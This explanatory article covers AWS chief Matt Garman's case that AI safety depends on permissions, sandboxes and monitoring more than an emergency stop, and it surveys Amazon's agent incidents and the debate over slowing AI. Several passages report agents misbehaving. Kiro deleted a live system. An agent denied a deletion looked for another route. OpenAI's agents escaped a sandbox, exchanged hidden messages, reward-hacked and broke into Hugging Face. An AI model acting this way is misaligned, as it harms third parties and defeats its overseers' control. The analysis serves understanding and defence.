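# Matt Garman's argument that AI safety cannot rely on an emergency brake

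## What Matt Garman said and who he is

On 23 November 2026, Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), published a blog post of about 1,300 words on how to make artificial intelligence safe. AWS is the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, including to the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Garman argued that safety has to come from the engineering around an AI system, meaning firm limits on what the system can access and constant monitoring of what it does. He argued that an emergency stop, or "kill switch", belongs in the design only as a last resort, and compared it to the emergency brake in a car. "No one relies on the emergency brake as their main source of protection," he wrote.

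Bensinger (2026) covered the post for Reuters the same day, in *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI safety*, and wrote of continuing fears about rogue AI and of voters who had just turned against the rapid building of data centres. The headline slightly overstates Garman's position, since he kept the emergency brake in his car analogy. TechRadar followed a day later with an article by Moore (2026), *'Get the foundation right'*. The rest of its headline says Garman holds that AI safety "can't rely on an 'emergency brake'" and asks companies "to be bold in their deployment". TechRadar's editors added underneath that he "looks to play down fears over AI". Garman was both proposing a method for making AI safe and encouraging companies to use more of it, and that encouragement is why his employer's business matters here.

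### Garman's career and what a cloud company does

Garman has spent most of his working life at Amazon. According to Del Rey (2024), in *Matt Garman rose from intern to AWS CEO*, he grew up in Scottsdale, Arizona, earned two degrees in industrial engineering at Stanford and worked in product jobs at start-ups for about five years. He came to Amazon as an intern in the summer of 2005, halfway through a business degree and before AWS opened to the public. He returned full-time in 2006 as a product manager, when the company had three salespeople. "We did everything," he has said of that period, including writing the product pages and working out the prices.

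Garman took charge of AWS's computing services in 2016 and of its sales and marketing four years later, according to Mobile World Live's *AWS lines up next CEO as Selipsky plots exit*. In 2021 Amazon passed him over for the top job at AWS and brought back a former executive, Adam Selipsky. Garman succeeded Selipsky on 3 June 2024. None of these posts was in AI research. He comes to AI safety after two decades of building computing infrastructure and selling it to banks, airlines and governments. These customers crave stability, the consultant Corey Quinn told Del Rey.

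Garman is optimistic about AI and jobs, perhaps more emphatically than anyone else the journalist Casey Newton had interviewed in his series on the subject. In Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, from mid-2026, Garman accepted that AI may change half of all white-collar jobs but did not accept that it will wipe them out. Newton noted that Amazon had cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs since the previous October, and that Garman was praising the value of labour while selling technology that may displace it.

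A cloud company such as AWS owns data centres, large buildings full of computers, and rents out their use over the internet. A firm can get a hundred servers within minutes, pay for an afternoon's use and hand them back. Garman was one of the first product managers of EC2, the AWS service that rents out servers. Netflix, Apple and Uber all run on AWS. Because many customers share the same machines, the cloud company has to make sure that no customer's program, whatever it does, can read or disturb another customer's data. Garman appeals to this experience in his post.

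### What AWS has at stake

AWS is the world's leading cloud provider, with Microsoft and Google closing the gap, according to AFP's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026). Amazon (2026) reported that AWS sales rose 39 per cent from a year earlier to $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AWS made less than a quarter of Amazon's sales but more than three-fifths of its operating profit, at $17.8 billion. Amazon is spending heavily to sustain this growth. D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, largely on AI data centres, up from $128 billion the year before.

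AWS earns money from AI in several ways. Its Bedrock service runs other companies' models and charges customers to use them. By October 2026 Bedrock offered frontier models, the most capable of their time, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and others from Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai. The volume of text it processed had grown nearly seventeenfold in a year. Amazon also builds its own models, some inside AWS and some in a unit devoted to artificial general intelligence, in part for its voice assistant Alexa, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). It also sells finished AI products that do office work. Platformer lists one that writes software, one for security, and a recruiting product, Amazon Connect Talent, that interviews job candidates by voice without human involvement.

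Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is AWS's closest partner, and AWS is its main partner for training, the long and expensive computation that produces a model. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS through April 2036, and Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.7 per cent of the company, along with loan notes that it can exchange for more shares, which would raise its stake to 23.8 per cent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*, valued Amazon's shares at $159 billion, using a price that Anthropic had set five days before Garman's post. Amazon also competes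 with Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, observed that Amazon and Google both rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell rival AI.

Amazon's relationship with OpenAI is mostly that of a supplier. Platformer reported that AWS had signed computing deals with OpenAI worth up to $100 billion by the middle of 2026. In its October results, Amazon listed a new agreement between AWS and OpenAI and mentioned an OpenAI-powered service on Bedrock that businesses can use to build and run agents.

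Garman therefore had a large financial interest in the question, though that doesn't settle whether he is right. A halt to new models would hurt Amazon both as a supplier of computing and as a shareholder. Customers who followed his advice would need the kinds of controls that AWS sells. He has been open about that demand, telling his company's conference in December that customers commonly name trust as what keeps them from using agents, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. AWS also has a financial reason to want controls that work, because a customer whose agent does serious damage is unlikely to rent more agents.

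### Agents, permissions and sandboxes

Garman's argument is mainly about AI agents. An agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer, for example by sending a message, buying something, deleting a file or writing code. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, gives much the same definition in *Agent Safety is a Box*. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* contrasts agents with two older kinds of software. Traditional programs carry out fixed instructions, and chatbots produce text that a person reads and may ignore. An agent plans a series of actions and carries them out itself, at machine speed and with real consequences.

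An accounts office might hand its supplier invoices to an agent, which can process and pay them, whereas a chatbot could only write about them. The agent opens the shared mailbox, reads an invoice, looks up the matching order, makes the payment and files the email. After each step, the program feeds the result back to the model, which picks the next step.

Suppose a fraudster writes in a supplier's name and asks for payment into a new bank account. A tired clerk might fall for this, and so might an agent. What happens next depends on the agent's permissions, the list of actions and data that the firm's computer systems allow it. If the office manager set the agent up under her own login, it has all her permissions. It can change the supplier's bank details, release the money, and open the salary files, which have nothing to do with invoices.

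Security engineers try to avoid this by following the rule of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the permissions its task needs. Under that rule, the agent in the accounts office might read the invoice mailbox and the order records, and pay up to £500 at a time into accounts already on file. It could not edit bank details. If the fraudulent email leads the model to try, the payment system blocks the change, whatever the model's reasons. This limit is an external control, meaning that software or hardware outside the model enforces it without the model's cooperation. An instruction to the agent never to change bank details offers much weaker protection, because it works only while the model follows it.

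A sandbox applies the same idea to a whole computing environment, which is closed off and meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. If the office wanted the agent to write small programs to tidy up the year's spreadsheets, it could have the agent work on copies, on a machine with no connection to the bank or the internet. A bad program would then ruin only the copies. AWS also makes sandboxes. Amazon listed a preview of Strands Box, an open-source sandbox in which developers set the rules for what an agent may do and reach.

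Permissions and sandboxes are meant to prevent harm, while an emergency stop cuts it short after it has begun. Somebody has to notice the trouble first, and the stop can't undo any irreversible harm done by then. Suppose the agent in the accounts office, this time with the manager's full permissions, pays one invoice every three seconds. If a clerk spots the fraud after ten minutes and presses the button immediately, two hundred payments will already have gone out.

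Prevention also has a gap, because permissions block only what somebody thought to forbid. If a fault in the mailbox makes one £400 invoice appear as new every minute, the agent can pay the same supplier all night without breaking a rule, since each payment is under the limit and goes to an account on file. Catching that requires monitoring, in which people or other programs watch what the system does, and someone then needs a way to halt the agent. Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for arranging several safeguards so that one can fail without harm following. Garman's car analogy is compatible with all of these safeguards. The dispute is over how much to rely on each, and whether limits that would contain an invoice agent would also contain a frontier model that is good at finding ways around them.

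### The main events, December 2025 to December 2026

- 2 December 2025: At re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas, Garman launches agents that work on software and security for long stretches on their own. He predicts "billions of agents inside of every company", according to Security Point Break's *AWS Launches AI Agents for Enhanced Security and Efficiency* (2025).
- January 2026: The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asks industry how to secure agents. AWS later sends a response.
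- February 2026: The Financial Times links outages at AWS to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which engineers had let make changes with minimal oversight, according to LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026). In a reply to Financial Times reporting on outages of its shopping site, Amazon blames user error for the one incident there that involved AI tools.
- 8 June 2026: Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We may be flying blind’*, reports on AWS's efforts to stop agents from straying off task.
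- Summer 2026: Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, suffers a breach.
- September 2026: Amazon calls for rigorous testing of AI models.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading.
- 23 November 2026: Garman publishes his post.
- 1 December 2026: In his keynote at re:Invent, Garman announces Greenlight, a service that holds agents to rules a company sets, as Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, reports. In an interview with Furrier (2026), *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, he describes agents as the cloud's new customers.

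## What Amazon learned from its own AI agents, December 2025 to June 2026

Much of what Garman recommended in November 2026 was already familiar inside Amazon. The company had spent the previous year pressing its engineers to use AI agents, and some of that work had gone wrong in public. Three of Amazon's senior technical staff had also argued that companies should control agents with firm limits outside the model. Two of them also reported that agents do better when the surrounding software gives them more information.

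### The agents of December 2025 and the employees' letter

On 2 December 2025, Garman launched three products that AWS called "frontier agents". Kiro autonomous agent writes software. AWS Security Agent reviews designs and code, and stages mock attacks on a company's applications to find weak points. AWS DevOps Agent helps fix and prevent failures in running systems. Their main selling point was how long they could work alone, which Amazon's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (2025) put at "hours or days without constant intervention".

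Amazon's own research found that development teams did best when they gave agents goals, ran several jobs at once and left the agents alone for longer, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AWS Unveils ‘Frontier Agents’ That Can Code, Test and Diagnose*. Garman told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the "next 80% to 90% of enterprise AI value" would come from agents. Fierce Network's *AWS debuts new Frontier Agents. Amazon workers aren't thrilled* reports that he described on stage a project to rebuild one of Amazon's internal systems. Amazon had expected the job to take 30 people 18 months, but six people using Kiro finished it in 76 days. That is about 15 person-months of work instead of 540, although the larger figure was only a forecast.

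Users also have fewer chances to catch a mistake when an agent works alone for days. Older coding assistants show developers each suggestion before they use it, but a developer who leaves an agent running overnight may see nothing until morning, after the agent has made its changes.

By the time of the launch, more than 1,000 Amazon employees had signed an open letter to Andy Jassy and his senior team objecting to how fast the company was moving on AI. They warned of "staggering damage to democracy, to our jobs, and to the earth". The signatories were a small fraction of a workforce of about 1.53 million (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). They gave job titles instead of names, and ranged from Whole Foods cashiers to IT support technicians. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the group behind the letter, later counted 1,235 employees and 4,034 outside supporters.

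The signatories wanted Amazon to run its data centres on renewable energy and to keep its AI out of violence, surveillance and mass deportation. They also asked for working groups of non-managers with a real say in whether and how their teams use AI. Amazon told Paoli that the charge of abandoning its climate commitments was "categorically false". The letter does not mention permissions or sandboxes, so it is not really a criticism of how Amazon secures its agents.

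The signatories complained of shorter deadlines and of orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes, and they had a point about wasteful use, at least. Amazon's leadership had put pressure on developers to use its AI coding tools, with a goal that 80 per cent do so every week. Lichtenberg reports that by the spring some employees were said to be running agents on meaningless tasks to climb KiroRank, a leaderboard that colleagues had built. Amazon closed it on 29 May 2026 and said that it discourages measuring developers by how much AI they use. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced that the company had also revised its guideline for software engineers in October to stress that results matter more than the choice of tools.

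### Brooker's box

Brooker's post of 12 January 2026 is the clearest account of how AWS engineers think about limiting agents. He defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and most of his argument follows from the part about tools. He calls the changes an agent makes through its tools side effects. He thinks what agents say also matters, but the post is almost entirely about side effects.

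If an agent can act only through tools, whoever controls the tools controls its actions. Brooker therefore proposes a "box", a layer of ordinary software around the agent that determines which tools it can call and what it can do with them. The box has to be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same request under the same conditions, which language models don't reliably do.

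Brooker puts the box outside the agent because limits inside it, such as instructions or training, must restrict how the agent thinks, and it is hard to do this with any guarantee without losing some of the flexibility that companies want. A conventional program stops when a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, whereas an agent can usually work out the new layout, but this flexibility also makes the agent hard to predict. Brooker considers alignment (making a model pursue what people intend) important, and he says that careful prompting helps agents succeed more often and at lower cost, but he considers such methods "insufficient for safety".

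He gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. If the box allows only one refund per order and no refund above the original price, total refunds can never exceed total sales, whatever the model does. This holds even under prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. But the guarantee is quite loose. The box doesn't improve the agent's decisions, so the agent could still refund every order in full to customers who had no claim to the money.

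To build such a box in the cloud, engineers run the agent in a closed environment that can connect only to a single gateway. The agent can use only the tools the gateway offers, and the gateway checks each tool request against a written policy. In the simplest case, the agent works for a particular person and has some of that person's permissions and no others. AWS, which employs Brooker, sells products for each part of the design he describes, though the design would work with anyone's software.

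The design works only if the agent has no other way out and, as Brooker adds in a footnote, cannot use a permitted tool to cause an effect that its makers never intended. The policy also has to be right. The sample policy in Brooker's post lets a refund agent issue refunds of less than 500 but does not count them, which leaves the same gap as the £500 payment limit in the accounts office. Enforcing his full rule would also require a record of earlier refunds.

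### The outages and the code safety reset

About four weeks before Brooker's post, AWS had a failure of the kind he was trying to prevent. The Financial Times first reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire, which covered both sides of the dispute that followed, engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December to a live system, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours in one region in mainland China.

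Amazon acknowledged the interruption but blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool and that no customer had enquired about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports Amazon's explanation that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper had also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

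The accounts of the December outage conflict less than the argument over them suggests. Kiro chose a drastic plan, and its permissions allowed it to carry the plan out. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but a person would probably have hesitated to delete a live system to fix it. Amazon's explanation is also a good argument for Brooker's box. If the permissions were at fault, the remedy is to narrow them, which works whether or not the model's judgement improves. Amazon said it had added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to production, the live systems that customers use.

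The newsletter Last Week in AWS complained that Amazon, in its response, was "spending more energy defending AI's reputation than defending its engineers'". A senior AWS employee had told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent solve problems without anyone stepping in.

The next failures affected far more people. Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents within a week in early March 2026. In the worst, shoppers could not check out or see prices or account details for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted a weekly meeting to the problem. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for that meeting. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going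 back to the third quarter of 2025, and the second left this out.

Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated, that AWS wasn't involved and that AI-written code had caused none of them. It said AI tools had played a role in only one, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems had then allowed a user's error "to have broader impact than it should have". The deleted passage is some evidence of a wider pattern, since someone at Amazon thought the connection worth writing down, but it doesn't show how many of the incidents AI-assisted changes caused.

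A box around the AI tool would not have prevented the wiki incident, because the tool took no action. It gave an engineer wrong information, and the engineer acted on it. Brooker had largely set this kind of harm aside when he chose to write about what agents do. Correcting the wiki would have helped. So would limiting how much of the site one engineer's change could affect, which is also an external control, but on the engineer.

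Reports differ on which rules changed. Treadwell told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that he would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site, according to internal documents that CNBC obtained. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools.

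Business Insider, again citing internal documents, described a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset". According to NDTV's summary, it covered 335 of the systems whose failure directly affects shoppers. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before deploying it. These rules seem to have applied whether or not anyone had used AI, so the report of the reset and Amazon's denial may both be accurate. Either way, Amazon chose to work more slowly on its most important retail systems for three months. An outside security expert had warned in Fortune (2026) that companies that hand coding to AI too quickly could skip safety checks and suffer long outages or lose data.

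### Why human approval wears out

Amazon's new reviews and Kiro's default of asking before it acts both relied on people paying attention. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued that people soon stop paying attention. "Human-in-the-loop isn't necessarily the gold standard," he said, referring to the requirement that a person approve an agent's actions before they take effect. The Next Web covered the interview in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*.

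Brandwine's explanation is what safety researchers call normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual way of working. In his example, a new nurse in a hospital emergency room responds to every alarm but becomes less diligent after weeks of false ones, and eventually somebody misses a real emergency. Similarly, he said, people who approve an agent's actions all day start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

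He offered an analogy and his own experience but no measurements, so it is hard to say how quickly attention fades or how much that matters in a given job. The argument is most convincing for frequent requests that are nearly always harmless. A clerk who has clicked "approve" two hundred times in a morning is probably no longer reading the requests. An engineer who reviews two changes a day to an important system is more likely to pay attention, which is one reason Amazon's code reviews could still be worth having.

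Brandwine would replace constant approval with what he calls "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show which agent acted on behalf of Eric, not just Eric's name. Whoever deployed an agent has to answer for what it does, for example when a script of its own making takes a system down. This may lead people to set agents up more carefully, and it helps investigators afterwards, but it will not stop a bad action already under way. It also leaves open whether the responsible person had enough control to deserve the blame. IBM has called the human in the loop a form of "liability laundering".

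Brandwine also described how agents get stuck without any attacker involved. Someone asks an agent to upgrade a database, and it becomes fixated on deleting the database and building a new one, much as Kiro reportedly did in December. When Amazon's engineers told such an agent only that it lacked permission to delete the database, it looked for another way to reach the same goal. It might, for instance, try to remove the server the database runs on.

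Amazon got better results when its engineers explained to the agent that the deletion would harm production and added to the original prompt an instruction not to cause such harm. Brandwine called the improvement dramatic but gave no figures. The finding complicates Brooker's case, because he had treated what the model is told as a matter of usefulness. An agent that keeps looking for other routes is more likely to find one that nobody thought to block. An explanation can reduce the number of attempts, and a hard limit still applies if the agent ignores the explanation.

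Brandwine said Amazon uses fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and a narrower set that software generates for each task. Employees and security teams partly negotiate these settings, because employees want agents to have broad access and security teams want to keep it narrow. Brandwine also noted that agents, unlike people, aren't restrained by the fear of losing a job or going to prison. Garman's later rule on agent permissions follows the same tradition of strict access control.

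### Agents that lose track of the system they are working on

Anoop Deoras, who directs applied science for agentic AI at AWS, was worried about a different failure, in which the agent is wrong about the state of the system it is changing. He told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that without proper safeguards on agents in live use, "we may be flying blind". He was discussing a paper he and his colleagues had just released, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about the harness, the software that carries out a model's tool requests and reports the results back to it.

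Gupta and colleagues call the problem the "intent-execution gap". The harness may change every matching line of a program when the model intended to change only one. It may also shorten a long report and leave out a failed test that the model needed to see. In both cases the model continues with a mistaken view of the system. This can get worse when a model reasons for too long without checking, because it starts to assume things about the system that it could have looked up.

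Most of their remedies give the model more information. Their harness returns the outcome of every command and any error message. When it has to shorten a long output, it cuts the middle and keeps the end, where the test results usually are. If the model requests an edit that could apply in several places, the harness rejects the edit and returns information that helps the model make a more precise request. Brandwine found something similar with the database, where a refusal also worked better with an explanation.

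The effect of the prompt's wording also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude models checked their surroundings more when the prompt set a number, such as 50 or more tool calls. With that prompt, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok often made empty tool calls until they reached the number. They did better with a general instruction to use tools as much as possible. A company that changes models may have to rewrite its prompts, but a spending limit in the payment system would stay the same.

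Gupta and colleagues tested the harness on four sets of programming tasks and analysed about 154,000 runs by 38 models. The harness matched or beat the published score in 61 of the 66 cases they could compare. The result is useful to AWS, which sells many companies' models and would like customers to believe that good performance does not depend on any one of them. The study measured how often agents finish programming tasks. It gives good reason to think that clear feedback makes agents more competent, but it did not measure how often they do damage.

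For safety in live use, Deoras turned to an external control, the sandbox. He compared it to the test systems that software engineers have long used to try out changes before release. In a sandbox, an agent can try an idea, fail harmlessly and correct itself before it touches anything that customers depend on. Without one, he said, an agent will either be too cautious or take actions that AWS considers very risky. He did not want customers to check more of the work instead. He thought understanding an agent's failures was the job of the scientists who build it, and said "we don't want to overwhelm" its users. In his view, users should direct the work "and then take the hands off".

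His team's own tests included an example of a sandbox failing. The closed environments supplied with one public set of programming tasks contained the later history of the code, where a model could find the fix it was supposed to work out for itself. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this raised the affected models' scores by up to 6.9 per cent. The leak affected only test results, but an agent in a company's sandbox could make similar use of a password or network connection left there by mistake.

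## The Hugging Face breach, the calls to slow down and Amazon's answer, July to October 2026

The sandboxes that leaked in Amazon's own tests exposed, at worst, the answers to programming exercises. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox during a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. Two months later, the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development, and Amazon, which had stayed out of the debate, publicly stated its position.

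### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August after an investigation with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet, but they could reach one internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. They exploited flaws in this service to get onto the internet and to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

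Agents had started doing this in training before the breach. One left the first message on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both in late May. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the package service, and the people who handled the outage did not know how much those earlier signs mattered. OpenAI's security staff closed one known route, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the hacking tests resume. By 8 July agents had found new ways out and a new place to leave messages, and on 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

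OpenAI found out on 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual use of credentials, and began stopping the test runs. A day later, it connected the activity with Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

By then the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and taken full control of one. They had obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and had copied some private test data into a public dataset. They had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. It quarantined the research model and paused some of the training of its latest models. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

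The agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's answers on other companies' computers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a score in a way that the makers of a task did not intend. The difficulty of the test probably encouraged them. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the right answer, some of them for days, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checked how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

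Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the breach as the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and carrying out an attack like this. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that other AI executives wanted to know more, but that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date and its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) describes as a response to the breach.

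Some people suspected that OpenAI's disclosure was advertising. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company that sells AI does benefit from stories about how capable its models are. The August account is harder to dismiss as publicity, because much of it concerns warnings that OpenAI missed and monitoring that it had not switched on.

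### Rogue AI or human error

In October the computer scientist Oren Etzioni debated the breach with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, in a video for the New York Post. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, calls Tegmark an AI "doomer" and says they disagreed over whether to blame rogue AI or human error for the breakout. Neither trusts companies to regulate themselves, though, and both want AI systems to follow least privilege, which means having only the access their work requires.

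OpenAI's investigation found evidence for both readings. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them noted in their written reasoning that it was probably outside their task, then carried on. One agent held back for this reason until another gave it the go-ahead. Others refused to join in, which suggests that a model could recognise the limits of the task. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced it. All this supports calling the agents rogue, at least in the sense that they did something harmful that no person had asked for.

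The breach can just as easily be blamed on human error. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It had tools that read a model's written reasoning as it works and flag signs of trouble, but did not use them on these tests. It restarted the tests after the July outage without understanding what the agents had been doing. OpenAI later found that running the test with ChatGPT's usual surrounding software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These estimates may overstate the safeguards' effectiveness, since OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for and had improved its monitors accordingly.

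Both readings can be right, because one explains why the agents attacked and the other why nobody stopped them sooner. The human-error reading is more comfortable for people who, like Garman, think safety is mainly an engineering problem, because engineers can correct their mistakes. It fits the missing monitoring very well but the sandbox escape less well, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

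The package service was the kind of permitted tool that Brooker had warned about in his footnote, one that agents could use in unintended ways. OpenAI had given the agents very little access, but it was still too much, because they needed the packages but didn't need the service supplying them to have its own route to the internet. OpenAI has since added defence in depth, with controls meant to ensure that compromising one service is not enough to reach the internet.

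OpenAI could halt the test runs once it knew about them, but it began doing so eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. A faster emergency stop would have made little difference without earlier detection. Under the company's new procedure, staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

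### Who wanted to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global AI slowdown in a 3,800-word essay on 12 September, days after an employee quit over safety.

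Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build its next generation. The second is the Hugging Face breach. It did little economic damage, but he thinks a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also warns other companies against treating the breach as OpenAI's failure alone, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

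Amodei proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, though compliance would be hard to verify.

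He says that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He cares about how companies use the time. He thought the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he believes that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

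Amodei wants developers to have more time to build and check their safeguards before the next, stronger model arrives, which is quite different from an emergency stop. His proposal leaves plenty of room for the kind of engineering Garman recommends. But unlike people who see no need to slow down, Amodei doubts that this engineering can keep up with the current pace of AI development.

Other AI leaders quickly took sides, and Huamani (2026) collected their responses for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported pacing and said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He acknowledged that monitoring and formal safety arguments have significant costs but thought they were well worth it. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, reposted the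 essay with the words "Dario is right". He also proposed his own check, which was to give competitors a week or two to review each new model, because they understand the technology and have a reason to keep one another honest.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies train on, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Huang said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. President Trump called the safety fears a hoax, according to *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (李, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

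The strongest objection to Amodei came from Karpf (2026), who also wanted AI companies restrained. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A coordinated slowdown could help whichever company is ahead, and Amodei himself writes that developers could take the extra time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a good reason to want somebody other than Anthropic to set the pace, but it is little evidence of whether the pace is too fast. Amodei's opponents also had interests, including Huang, who sells the equipment that faster development requires.

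The proposals became more specific in November, when Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. The essay's opening is closer to Garman's outlook than the first essay was. Amodei argues that how dangerous AI becomes depends largely on its developers and the societies that govern them. He thinks much depends on how carefully developers train a model and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about AI more than he argues for it.

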